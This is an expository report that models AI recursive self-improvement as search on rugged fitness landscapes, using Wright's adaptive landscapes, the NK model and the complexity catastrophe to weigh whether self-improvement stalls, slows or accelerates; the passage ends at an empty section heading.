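# Recursive self-improvement modeled as search on rugged fitness landscapes

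## Self-improvement as a search through possible designs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which in turn designs a better one still. People have argued since the 1960s about whether such a process would speed up, slow down, or stop. One way to study the question is to treat the process as a search. The set of possible AI systems is enormous, and a system that improves itself has to find the better ones. Evolutionary biologists have worked on searches of this kind for almost a century. One of their main results is that a searcher can get stuck early on a mediocre design because the design's parts depend too strongly on one another. It is much less clear whether this result applies when the searcher is itself being improved.

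### Fitness landscapes

The biologists' tool is the fitness landscape, which the American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced at a congress in 1932. *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) reviews Wright's paper in detail. Wright started from the number of possible gene combinations. Geneticists at the time knew of about 400 mutations in the fruit fly, and even on modest assumptions the possible combinations far outnumbered the particles in the universe. Any real species therefore occupies a tiny part of the field of combinations, which raises the question of how it ever reaches the rest.

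Evolution has to search in steps, which Wright's diagrams show as changes to one gene at a time. With five genes that each come in two versions, there are 32 combinations, and each is one change away from five others and two changes away from ten. The height of each combination represents how well its carriers survive and reproduce. Wright was sure that the result would be a "rugged field" with a vast number of separate peaks, where "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak" and no further. Higher peaks may exist, but reaching them requires crossing a valley of less fit combinations, which selection weeds out. Wright considered getting from lower peaks to higher ones the central problem of evolution.

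The same picture applies to engineering. Suppose a mechanic can swap three parts of a bicycle: the fork (plain, or with mounts for a disc brake), the front hub (plain, or with a disc on it) and the front brake (a rim brake, or a disc caliper). That makes eight possible bicycles. The scores below are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Disc parts add weight and bring no benefit until all three are in place. A caliper with no disc to grip, or no mount to hold it, can't stop the bicycle.

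| Fork | Hub | Brake | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plain | plain | rim | 6.0 |
| mounts | plain | rim | 5.9 |
| plain | disc | rim | 5.8 |
| mounts | disc | rim | 5.7 |
| plain | plain | caliper | 0 |
| mounts | plain | caliper | 0 |
| plain | disc | caliper | 0 |
| mounts | disc | caliper | 9.0 |

Each row of the table is a *design*, a complete specification of the thing being improved, and its score is its *fitness*. The *move set* is the list of changes the mechanic can make in one step, which here are swaps of a single part. Two designs are neighbours if they are one move apart, so every bicycle in the table has three neighbours. The *fitness landscape* consists of the designs, their neighbour relation and their scores. A mechanic who makes one swap at a time, and keeps it only if the score rises, is on an *adaptive walk*. The walk ends at a *local optimum*, or local peak, which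 is a design fitter than all its neighbours. The table has two local optima. The full disc-brake bicycle scores 9, the highest score in the table, and the ordinary rim-brake bicycle scores 6. A mechanic who starts with the rim-brake bicycle keeps none of the three possible swaps, because they lower the score to 5.9, 5.8 and 0.

The trap arises because the parts interact. Fitting the caliper lowers the score by 6 points on the ordinary bicycle but raises it by 3.3 on one that already has the right fork and hub. Biologists call such dependence *epistasis*. Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, note that a landscape can have several peaks only if it contains a strong form of epistasis, in which two changes each switch between harmful and helpful depending on whether the other is present. Without epistasis, the landscape is smooth and has one peak. A *rugged*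 landscape, by contrast, has many local optima, and neighbouring designs have only weakly related scores.

Whether a design is a local optimum also depends on the move set. If a conversion kit lets the mechanic change all three parts in one move, the rim-brake bicycle is no longer a local optimum, even though every design's score stays the same.

The landscape picture may mislead. Wright drew it as contour lines on paper, though he knew that a faithful drawing would need about 9,000 dimensions. Pigliucci objects that no measure of distance lets one place genotypes side by side on such a sheet, and thinks the metaphor may have led biologists to pursue problems that do not exist. The objection to the drawing does not apply to a list of designs with neighbours and scores, like the table. The list is still subject to the concern that a space with thousands of dimensions may contain routes around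 a valley that no drawing would reveal.

### What recursive self-improvement means

The classic statement is by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, Good argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Two of the fullest later treatments, Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), start from this passage.

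The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Yudkowsky's writing of 2001 and 2007, where it meant improvement that increases the capacity to improve, not just performance at some task. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, requires the system to get better at improving itself, so engineering a faster kind of memory counts but buying more memory does not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also counts a research operation made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. The process therefore doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. Based on what these accounts share, this report defines recursive self-improvement as improvement in which the system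 being improved also does the improving, so that gains can feed back into the search.

In 2015, Yampolskiy described recursive self-improvement as purely theoretical, with no working example. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that AI companies are starting to pursue it. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), weak self-improvement loops that still involve humans are arguably already operating.

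To put such a system on a landscape, one has to choose what counts as the design. It might be just the *scaffold*, meaning the code, prompts and tools that make a language model an agent, or it might also include the model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the design very broadly, as a whole AI research operation, including the processes that train, test and deploy each successor. A step is then one change to any part of the design, such as an edited function or a new training recipe.

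*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes revisions that vanish at the end of an episode, updates that persist, and changes to the procedures that generate and evaluate future updates. In landscape terms, a temporary revision leaves the system where it was, while a persistent update moves it. A change to the procedures may alter the set of possible moves or the heights of the landscape, which no mutation does in Wright's picture.

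The search also needs a way to evaluate designs. In biology, survival and reproduction determine which designs persist. For AI systems, a benchmark or a person typically does the evaluation, and Yampolskiy points out that it is often unclear whether a change to general-purpose software is an improvement, since it may help in one domain and hurt in another. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), AIs design their descendants, while humans decide how much computing power each lineage gets, and that allocation is the lineage's fitness.

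The analogy with biological evolution weakens because, in recursive self-improvement, the design being improved also does the searching. Mutation and selection work, to a first approximation, the same way however fit a species becomes, but an improvement to a self-improving system may change how it looks for the next one. Two properties of each design therefore matter, its current fitness and its capacity to yield better designs later, which biologists call *evolvability*. A design can be strong in one and weak in the other. Chalmers allows for this by distinguishing a capacity that amplifies itself, perhaps programming ability, from the capacities people care about, which rise with it only if the two are correlated. In Harris's model, long-run success depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does, not on the program's own fitness, and without further assumptions fitness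 can keep falling forever.

### Stall, slowdown and acceleration

Discussions of self-improvement often conflate three outcomes. In a *stall*, no available move yields an improvement. In a *slowdown*, improvements remain, but each takes longer to find than the last. In an *acceleration*, each takes less time to find than the last.

Yampolskiy's example of a stall is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, run on its own source code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more passes nothing changes. (The figures are illustrative.) Chalmers describes a similar-looking case in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Some change always helps, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. That system has stopped for practical purposes, though it is not on a peak. Other systems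 slow down but can still improve without limit. If gains are equal in size and the *n*th takes *n* months, the hundredth takes more than eight years, but the total keeps growing.

Whether progress accelerates depends on how it is measured. If a system doubles its score every year, each ten-point gain takes less time than the last, but each doubling takes the same time. Chalmers similarly argues that an argument for explosion that succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. A stall at a local peak doesn't depend on the scale, because any rescaling that keeps the designs in the same order also keeps every local peak. Accelerating growth also need not become infinite in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a vertical asymptote.

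These outcomes can also occur in sequence. A system may improve faster and faster as it climbs a slope, then stall at the top, so past acceleration is weak evidence against a later stall.

### The argument for stalling

The argument that self-improving systems stall has four premises.

- S1: The space of designs is rugged.
- S2: The system moves by small changes, and keeps a change only if it helps at once.
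- S3: Such walks end early, on mediocre peaks.
- S4: Becoming more capable does not free the system from its peak.

If all four hold, the system climbs to a local peak well below the best designs and stays there. No author seems to have set out all four together, so this version is a composite.

S1 and S2 come from Wright, who applied them to living species. Parks and colleagues say that a real population behaves roughly as S2 requires only if helpful mutations are so rare that one genotype takes over before the next mutation arrives. S3 comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, whose NK model generates random landscapes of adjustable ruggedness. S3 does not follow from S1 and S2 alone, because a landscape could have a million local peaks, nearly all of them almost as high as the highest. A search that got stuck on such a landscape would usually end up near the maximum height.

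Writers on AI have raised similar worries, mostly in passing. Chalmers considers the objection that human intelligence sits at a local maximum, with no easy path from systems like us to smarter ones, but doesn't find it very plausible. Yampolskiy expects ordinary self-adapting software, including evolutionary algorithms, to run out of easy improvements quickly, but thinks truly recursive systems would in theory escape diminishing returns.

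Wright did not need S4, because nobody supposed that a fitter fruit fly would be better at evolving. A machine that searches for its own successor might well be better at searching once it has improved, and the stalling argument holds only if this does not help. The closest thing to a model of this issue is *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, which places an AI on an artificial landscape of algorithms where height represents search power. In each round the AI climbs a step if it can, then examines every point in a block around itself, and the block grows with its intelligence. When the block is wide enough to include a higher peak, the AI jumps there. Nine of 14 runs showed at least one such discontinuity after the first time step.

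The model builds in the opposite of S4. niplav names that as a place where the reasoning could fail, since greater intelligence might not bring a faster search of the space of algorithms. Chalmers likewise allows that more intelligent systems need not be better designers. (niplav has since backed away from the model, partly because its landscape makes most algorithms middling when most ought to be useless.)

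Harris rejects S2 for advanced AI and replaces the walk among neighbours with a branching tree, on which a system may write a successor that has little in common with itself. Even some sceptics about an intelligence explosion do not rely on S4. The essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* grants that intelligence "can jump fitness gaps" and instead considers whether it "quickly hits diminishing returns", which would be a reason to expect a slowdown.

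### The argument for acceleration

The opposing argument needs only two premises.

- A1: Each gain makes the system better at finding the next.
- A2: This outpaces the rising difficulty of finding it.

A1 is Good's central idea. He offers hardly any argument for A2. He writes that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and Yudkowsky remarks that many people have since questioned this.

Chalmers gives a more careful version, whose main assumption is a *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that the first machine smarter than any human exceeds its creator by some amount δ. If each machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, then by induction the series passes any given level, so long as δ does not shrink in real terms. Chalmers measures the capacity to design by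 the quality of the result, so the thesis already allows for the next design being harder to find. The thesis alone rules out a stall but not a slowdown, since each generation could take twice as long as the one before. To conclude that superintelligence will come soon, Chalmers adds a separate premise that such machines will run on much faster hardware than ours.

Yudkowsky comes closest to stating A1 and A2 together, as a question about returns on reinvested cognitive work. He compares the process to a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons that result from one neutron. If improvements yield too little further improvement (*k* below 1), the process fizzles; if slightly more than enough, it grows about as economies do; if far more than enough, it explodes. The case he sketches for a fizzle rests on the size of search spaces, in which exponentially more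 computing yields only a linear gain, and doesn't mention peaks or valleys. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* draws nearly the same contrast, between a "recursive gain" from capability to research productivity and a "frontier hardness", and adds the delay before a gain in capability speeds up research.

S4 and A1 can both be true of the same system, although they appear to contradict each other. If the mechanic with the rim-brake bicycle learns to work a thousand times faster, every swap takes seconds, but each of the three possible swaps still makes the bicycle worse. To get to the disc-brake bicycle, the mechanic has to improve in some other way, by changing several parts at once or by accepting a worse bicycle for a while.

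## The NK model and how far a hill climber gets

Wright's diagrams show that a climber can end up in a trap, but not how many traps there are or how soon a climber meets one. In *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, Kauffman and Weinberger (1989) described a family of artificial landscapes on which both questions have numerical answers. They wanted to study how antibodies improve during an immune response, but the mathematics is not specific to antibodies, or even to biology.

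### How the model works

A design in the NK model has N parts. In the simplest version each part has two possible states, 0 and 1, which makes 2^N designs. Every part makes a contribution to fitness, and the contribution depends on the part's own state and on the states of K other parts. K can be anything from 0 to N − 1. These K + 1 parts can be in 2^(K+1) combinations of states, and the model assigns each combination a random number between 0 and 1. The resulting list is the part's table. Each part has its own table, and the fitness W of a design is the average of the N contributions that its parts look up:

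W = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

The model draws the random numbers once, after which the landscape is fixed. Kauffman and Weinberger use random numbers because real interactions are too complicated to work out one by one, but their overall statistics may resemble those of random tables. With N = 96 and K = 2, there are 96 tables of eight numbers each, and those 768 numbers determine the fitness of about 8 × 10^28 designs.

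Each move changes one part. This affects the part's own contribution and those of all parts that depend on it, K + 1 contributions on average. The landscape therefore becomes more rugged as K increases. When K is small, neighbouring designs share nearly all their contributions and have similar fitness, whereas at K = N − 1 they share none.

### A landscape with three parts

Kauffman and Weinberger give a complete example with N = 3 and K = 2, so each part depends on both of the others.

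| Design | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

The landscape has two local peaks, 100 (fitness 0.83) and 111 (fitness 0.70). A climber that starts at 011 can move to 001 (0.50), 010 (0.43) or 111 (0.70), and only the move to 111 is uphill. From there, the better peak is two changes away, through either 110 (0.63) or 101 (0.40). Both are lower than 111, so the climber stays at 0.70.

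Other starting points offer more than one uphill move. A *greedy* walk always moves to the fittest neighbour, while a *random* uphill walk picks any of the fitter neighbours with equal probability. From 000, a greedy climber goes to 100. A random climber is equally likely to go to 001, and from there the only way up leads through 011 to the lower peak. Over all eight starting designs, the greedy climber reaches the better peak from five, and the random climber reaches it a third of the time.

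### Three kinds of epistasis

Fixing one of the three parts leaves four combinations of the other two, which form a square with a design at each corner. The example has six such squares, which happen to include two of each kind of epistasis that biologists distinguish.

In *magnitude epistasis*, one change affects the size of another change's effect on fitness, but not its direction. With part 3 off, switching part 1 on raises fitness from 0.47 to 0.83 if part 2 is off, and from 0.43 to 0.63 if part 2 is on. The gain is smaller in the second case, but a climber would make the change either way.

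In *sign epistasis*, a change that helps in one setting hurts in another. With part 1 at 0, switching part 2 on lowers fitness from 0.47 to 0.43 if part 3 is off, and raises it from 0.50 to 0.53 if part 3 is on. Part 3 helps in both cases, so a climber can still reach the best corner by changing part 3 first. Sign epistasis thus prevents a climber from making the same changes in some orders. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known 2006 study by Weinreich and colleagues of five mutations that together make a bacterial enzyme much better at resisting an antibiotic. Resistance rises at every step in only 18 of the 120 possible orders of the five mutations.

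*Reciprocal sign epistasis* is sign epistasis in both directions. A climber at 100 loses fitness by switching on either part 2 (which lowers fitness to 0.63) or part 3 (0.40). Once either one is on, switching on the other raises fitness, because it leads to 111. The states 110 and 101 form the valley between the two peaks. The bicycle in the previous section has the same structure. Once the hub has a disc, adding only the brake caliper or only the fork mounts makes the bicycle worse, but adding both makes it better.

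This is the strong form of epistasis mentioned in the previous section. Poelwijk and colleagues proved in 2011 that every landscape with several peaks must contain it. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) extended the result in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*, showing that the minimum number of such squares in a landscape with *n* peaks is *n* − 1.

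The converse is false, as the example shows. In its other reciprocal square, where part 2 is at 0, 001 looks like a peak because 000 and 101 are both worse. But the climber at 001 can also switch on part 2 and move up to 011, so a part outside the square provides a way around the valley. According to Srivastava and colleagues, a landscape with enough parts may have a single peak even though almost every pair of parts shows reciprocal sign epistasis. Someone who finds two changes to a system that work only in combination has therefore found a valley, but has not shown that the system is on a local peak.

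### No dependence and complete dependence

At K = 0, no part affects any other. Each part has a better and a worse state, so the design with every part in its better state is the only peak. A random starting design has about half its parts in the worse state. The climber fixes these one at a time, in any order, and reaches the peak after about N/2 steps. No single change moves fitness by more than 1/N.

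At K = N − 1 every change gives all N parts a new random contribution, and the fitness of a design carries no information about the fitness of its neighbours. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, counted the peaks of such a landscape with a symmetry argument. A design and its N neighbours have N + 1 fitness values, all drawn at random. Each of them is equally likely to be the highest, so the design is a peak with probability 1/(N + 1). Since there are 2^N designs, the expected number of peaks is

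2^N / (N + 1)

For N = 3 this gives two, which is what the example has. For N = 96 it gives about 8 × 10^26.

Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, point out that this formula shows both sides of an old dispute were right. Wright expected a vast number of peaks. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher replied that peaks should be rare in a space with many dimensions, because every direction from a peak has to lead down. With 96 parts, only one design in 97 is a peak, but the space is so large that there are still too many peaks to count.

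For N = 16 and K = 15, the formula gives 3,855 peaks, but Kauffman and Weinberger's own simulation found an average of 4,370 over ten landscapes, a difference they could not explain. The difference is too large to be chance, because Pahujani and Krug's expression for the variance implies a standard deviation of only about 41 peaks for a landscape of this size. The derivation is so short that a flaw in the simulation seems much more likely than an error in the formula, and the other peak counts in the same table may also be somewhat too high.

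On a fully random landscape, each step of a random uphill walk roughly halves the share of neighbours that are fitter. Let the rank of a design be the share of all designs that are less fit, and suppose the climber starts at an average design, with a rank of 0.5. Its neighbours are a random sample of the whole space, so about half of them are fitter. The climber moves to one of these at random, so its new rank is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and is 0.75 on average. On average, a quarter of its neighbours are then fitter, and an eighth are after the next step. The number of changes the climber must try to find an improvement therefore roughly doubles with each step, so the walk slows down before it stalls, in the terms of the previous section.

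The walk is likely to end once the share of fitter neighbours has fallen to about 1/N, since the climber can then expect only one fitter neighbour among N. Halving that share at each step takes about log₂ N steps, which Kauffman and Levin derived as an upper bound. For N = 96, this is 6.6 steps. The true average is lower because the steps vary in size, each multiplying the distance to the top rank by a random factor between 0 and 1. The factor's ordinary average is 1/2, but repeated multiplication depends on its geometric mean, which is 1/e, or about 0.37. The walk therefore takes about ln N steps, or 4.6 for N = 96. Kauffman and Weinberger's simulated walks took 5.1 steps with 96 parts and 2.7 with eight, so a design with twelve times as many parts allowed fewer than twice as many improvements.

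A greedy climber stops even sooner. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015) gives its average walk on a large random landscape as e − 1 steps, about 1.7, whatever the number of parts, N. The first step takes the climber to the best of N random designs. The climber takes a second step only if the best of the next N is better still, which has probability 1/2. For a third step, the best designs of three successive batches must come in ascending order, which has probability 1/6. The average number of steps is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + … = e − 1.

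### Between the extremes

In most systems of interest, each part depends on some of the others but not all. Kauffman and Weinberger simulated 100 uphill walks, each from a random start, for various values of N and K. With 96 parts and each part's K partners chosen at random, the average walk had the following length.

| K | Steps to a local peak |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 44.5 |
| 8 | 34.7 |
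| 16 | 21.6 |
| 24 | 16.0 |
| 48 | 9.3 |
| 95 | 5.1 |

On the smooth landscape at K = 0, the walk would take about 48 steps. A little interdependence barely shortens it, and it falls to a third of that length only when each part depends on about 24 others.

As K rises, the number of peaks grows much faster than the walks shrink. With 16 parts, Kauffman and Weinberger found 26 peaks at K = 2, 184 at K = 4 and 1,109 at K = 8. *Critical properties of complex fitness landscapes* (2010) reports a count of every peak in one landscape with N = 20 and K = 4. That landscape had 679 peaks among 1,048,576 designs, or fewer than one in 1,500. For the same N with full interdependence, the formula gives about 50,000 peaks.

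Antibodies typically gain six to eight mutations as they mature. Kauffman and Weinberger matched this figure by setting K to about 40. Two years earlier, Kauffman and Levin had modeled the same process as a walk on a fully random landscape with roughly 1,000 neighbours per design. They predicted about ten steps at most and also considered that a good fit. If two such different landscapes both fit the same observation, the length of a walk is weak evidence of how strongly the parts interact.

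K also doesn't specify which parts interact with which, and this affects how long walks last. Kauffman and Weinberger thought it made little difference, but their tables show that walks with N = 96 and K = 8 last 34.7 steps if each part's partners are random and 27.7 if they are its neighbors in a row. Nowak and Krug compared these arrangements with a third, in which the parts form separate blocks and interact only within their block. Walks were longest with random partners and shortest with blocks.

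*Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, by Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), gives the most general analysis of the number of peaks. They use a measure called γ, the correlation between the effect of a change in one design and the effect of the same change in a neighbouring design. It is 1 without epistasis, 0 on a fully random landscape, and 1 − K/(N − 1) in the NK model. For a broad class of landscapes in which no part has a special role, they prove that the expected number of peaks depends only on γ, the number of parts and the number of states per part. They also find that grouping the interactions into blocks raises the number of peaks moderately. Concentrating the interactions in a small subset of the parts sharply reduces the number, even if the average amount of epistasis stays the same.

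The peak formula shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose that 96 parts form 48 pairs, and that the two parts of a pair depend only on each other. Each pair is a fully random landscape with N = 2, which has 4/3 peaks on average, so the whole landscape has an average of (4/3)^48, or about a million, peaks. Now suppose that ten of the 96 parts all depend on one another and the other 86 are independent. The average part still has about one partner, but the expected number of peaks is only (2^10)/11, or about 93.

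A landscape with many peaks doesn't necessarily trap a climber at a low one, either. A design made of 32 separate copies of the three-part example has 2^32 peaks, more than four billion, but the climber improves each copy independently and reaches at least 0.70 in every one.

### Which peaks a climber can reach

Kauffman and Levin concluded that on a fully random landscape, uphill walks from any one design lead to only a tiny fraction of the peaks. They estimated the number of reachable peaks by multiplying the number of choices at each step of a typical walk (N, then N/2, then N/4, and so on). For N = 96, the product is about 36 million, while the landscape has about 8 × 10^26 peaks.

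Later mathematical work has overturned this conclusion. Srivastava and colleagues cite a result that, on random landscapes with four states per part, as in DNA, an average of about 53% of designs have an uphill path to a given peak. The average design therefore has uphill paths to about 53% of the peaks. For parts with two states, Pahujani and Krug's threshold for the existence of such paths implies about 28%. Kauffman and Levin's estimate left out roundabout paths, which gain a little at each step and sometimes undo earlier changes. Any particular long path is very unlikely to go uphill all the way, but there are so many long paths that some do.

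A climber that picks among fitter neighbours at random rarely follows these paths, because each step uses up about half of the remaining room for improvement. Reia and Campos (2020), in *Analysis of statistical correlations between properties of adaptive walks in fitness landscapes*, simulated walks on two measured protein landscapes and on NK landscapes, and found that climbers mostly used the shortest paths. Nowak and Krug tried a "reluctant" walk, which always takes the smallest available gain, whereas a greedy walk takes the largest. On fully random landscapes, the reluctant walk lasted about N/2 steps. On NK landscapes with random partners, it could last several times as many steps as the design has parts, so each part changed more than once. The reluctant climber ended higher than the greedy one for some values of K, but lower on fully random landscapes. How soon a climber stalls on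 a given landscape therefore depends partly on how it chooses among improvements.

Landscapes with small K have far fewer peaks, but in one respect they are harder to cross. Srivastava and colleagues report that as N grows with K fixed, the probability that any uphill path connects two distant designs falls to zero. With so few interactions, some groups of parts show reciprocal sign epistasis whatever the rest of the design looks like, so no change elsewhere opens a way around the valley. On a more interconnected landscape, a change elsewhere might open one, as part 2 did for the climber at 001. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that ruggedness alone is a poor predictor of whether a climber can reach the high peaks.

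### Long jumps

All of these walks change one part at a time. If a climber may also change two parts at once, some peaks stop being peaks. On a fully random landscape with 96 parts, a design now has 4,656 neighbours instead of 96, and it is a peak only if it beats all of them. Kauffman and Levin's formula for this case gives one peak per 4,657 designs, down from one per 97. That still leaves more than 10^25 peaks, and the climber has far more changes to check.

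Kauffman and Levin then took this idea to its limit. On most landscapes, a design's fitness is correlated with that of nearby designs, but the correlation weakens with distance. Beyond a distance called the *correlation length*, it is practically zero. They compare this to hiking in the Alps, where a point one metre away has almost the same altitude and a point 50 kilometres away could have any. A *long jump* changes so many parts at once that it lands beyond the correlation length. Every long jump is therefore a fresh random draw from the whole space, however smooth the landscape is locally.

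A long jumper is never trapped on a local peak, because it can in principle land on any design, but improvements take longer and longer to find. A climber of rank 0.5 needs two jumps on average to find something better. That improvement puts it, on average, halfway between its old rank and the top, so the next one takes about four jumps, the one after that about eight, and so on. After G jumps the climber has made about log₂ G improvements.

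This is the halving rule again, without the stop at the end. It ignores variation in step size, so it again overestimates the number of improvements. For an exact count, the *n*th random draw has a 1/*n* probability of being the best so far, so the expected number of records after *G* jumps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*G*, which grows like ln *G*. A thousand jumps yield about seven records, and a million yield about 14.

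Kauffman and Levin tested their rule on two problems that don't involve random tables. The first was a model of gene regulation, in which 50 or 100 genes switch each other on and off. Networks were scored on how closely their stable pattern of activity matched a target. In each generation, Kauffman and Levin copied the best network, left one copy unchanged, rewired half of the connections in each of the others, and kept the best result. The number of improvements followed the logarithmic rule closely. The second was the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, in this case 100. Each doubling of the number of generations added about 0.8 improvements, compared with the 1 predicted by the halving rule and the 0.69 predicted by the exact count.

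A larger population of searchers reaches higher fitness, but it doesn't set new records more often than a single searcher would. Suppose that 1,000 searchers each make one random jump per generation. The chance that the hundredth generation contains a new record is still 1/100, because every earlier generation had 1,000 tries too.

Long jumps also waste information. In the travelling salesman problem, Kauffman and Levin compared swapping one pair of cities per trial with making two, three or four swaps at once. With single swaps, progress was fast at first and then stopped. With two or three swaps, the search kept finding improvements for much longer. Four swaps did worse than three, and full long jumps did worse still. They explained that a search that has found a good hill should climb it, whereas a long jump leaves it at once.

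Kauffman and Levin expected a population with a mixture of small and large changes to combine the two. Early on, when improvements are easy to find, large jumps bring the biggest gains. Later, good jumps become rare and the population climbs the nearest hill by small steps. At the top it waits until a jump lands on a better hill, then climbs again. Each wait is typically more than twice as long as the one before, because the climb in between has raised the fitness that the next jump must beat. They thought technology would follow the same course. In their example, the bicycle, it was easy to think of many different improvements to the first crude model, and it has become hard to find even small ones. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) refines the idea with walks in which the probability of a move depends on both the gain in fitness and the number of mutations required, so the climber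 can cross a valley without jumping blindly.

Jumps may have to be very long. In *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, Chen and Tang (2025) studied large landscapes on which K is a fixed proportion of N. They prove that exponentially many designs are nearly as good as the best one, and that these designs differ from one another about as much as designs picked at random, or in about half their parts. They also prove that near the maximum, every path of small steps between these designs loses fitness on the way. At lower levels of fitness, paths that avoid this loss do exist if K is a small enough fraction of N.

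Premise S3 of the stalling argument says that uphill walks end early, on mediocre peaks. The simulations support "early" only if each part depends on a substantial share of the others. A climber with 96 parts and K = 2 does get stuck, but only after about as many improvements as it would have made on a smooth landscape. The next section covers whether the peaks are mediocre. S3 also relies on S2, the premise that the system moves by small changes and keeps only those that help at once. If the system can also make long jumps, it slows down severely instead of stalling. If the wait doubles with each improvement, a system that found its first improvement in a day would need more than 1,400 years to find its twentieth. That figure assumes that the system jumps blindly. The doubling rule would not apply if the system had some idea of which distant designs were worth trying.

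## The complexity catastrophe and the assumptions behind it

The stalling argument depends on local peaks being mediocre as well as easy to get stuck on. The main evidence that they are mediocre is a result Kauffman called the *complexity catastrophe*. As N and K grow together, the fitness of the peaks that uphill walks reach falls towards the average across the landscape, which is 0.5 when the contributions are random numbers between 0 and 1. On a very large and densely connected landscape, a climber would therefore end up with a design hardly better than one picked at random.

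Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations suggest that this happens whenever K grows in proportion to N, even if K is below its maximum. The table gives the mean fitness at the end of 100 random uphill walks, with each part's partners chosen at random.

| N | K = 4 | K = N/2 | K = N − 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 48 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 96 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

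When K is half of N, walks end at lower fitness in large systems than in small ones, and fitness falls more steeply with size when every part depends on every other. It does not fall when K stays at 4. Kauffman and Weinberger took this as a hint of a "construction requirement": a large system keeps good, reachable peaks only if each part interacts with few others.

### Why the peaks fall

The fall comes from averaging. With full interdependence, a design's fitness is the average of N independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Each number has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. Averaging them leaves the mean at 0.5 and divides the standard deviation by √N. With 96 parts, the standard deviation is 0.029, so about two thirds of all designs score between 0.47 and 0.53.

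A peak is the best of N + 1 such designs, namely itself and its N neighbours. The best of *n* draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the mean, which gives

peak height ≈ 0.5 + 0.289 × √(2 ln(N + 1) / N)

For N = 96, the best of 97 draws is about 3.02 standard deviations above the mean, and the formula gives 0.59, compared with 0.58 in the simulated walks. The logarithm grows much more slowly than N, so the formula's second term shrinks towards zero, and peaks fall to about 0.53 with 1,000 parts and 0.51 with 10,000.

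The small discrepancy at N = 96 has two sources. The √(2 ln *n*) rule gives values that are somewhat too high when *n* is this small, and a more accurate calculation puts the typical peak at 0.574. Walks end a little higher than that because they tend to stop on unusually high peaks. The rank of a typical peak on a fully random landscape falls short of 1 by about 1/N. According to Nowak and Krug, the endpoint of a random uphill walk falls short by only 0.62/N, and that of a greedy walk by 0.40/N. Their formula gives 0.579 for the end of a random walk at N = 96, which agrees with the simulation.

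In the complexity catastrophe, a typical peak's score falls as the number of parts grows, but its rank among all designs improves. A typical peak is fitter than about 99% of designs when there are 96 parts, and 99.9% when there are 1,000. The climber does find exceptional designs, but scores crowd so closely around 0.5 that these are barely better than ordinary ones. Changing the scale of fitness without changing the order of designs leaves the local peaks the same, but it can change whether they count as mediocre. For example, if buyers always choose the better of two products, however small the difference, a score of 0.53 might be worth far more than 0.50.

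A peak can also be compared with the best design in the space. On a fully random landscape, the best design is the highest of 2^N draws, and the number of draws grows fast enough to offset the narrowing of the scores. In *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, Durrett and Limic (2003) calculated that when contributions are always negative and average −1, the best design scores about −0.23 per part, however large N becomes. The same method applied to contributions between 0 and 1 gives about 0.81 for N = 96. The simulated climber's score of 0.58 is about a quarter of the way from the average design to the best one, and this share shrinks towards zero as N grows.

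Without interdependence, the best design scores only about 0.67. Dense interdependence raises the best possible score but makes the design that achieves it much harder to find. The catastrophe is a failure of the search and does not imply that large interconnected systems must perform badly.

### Moderate interdependence helps

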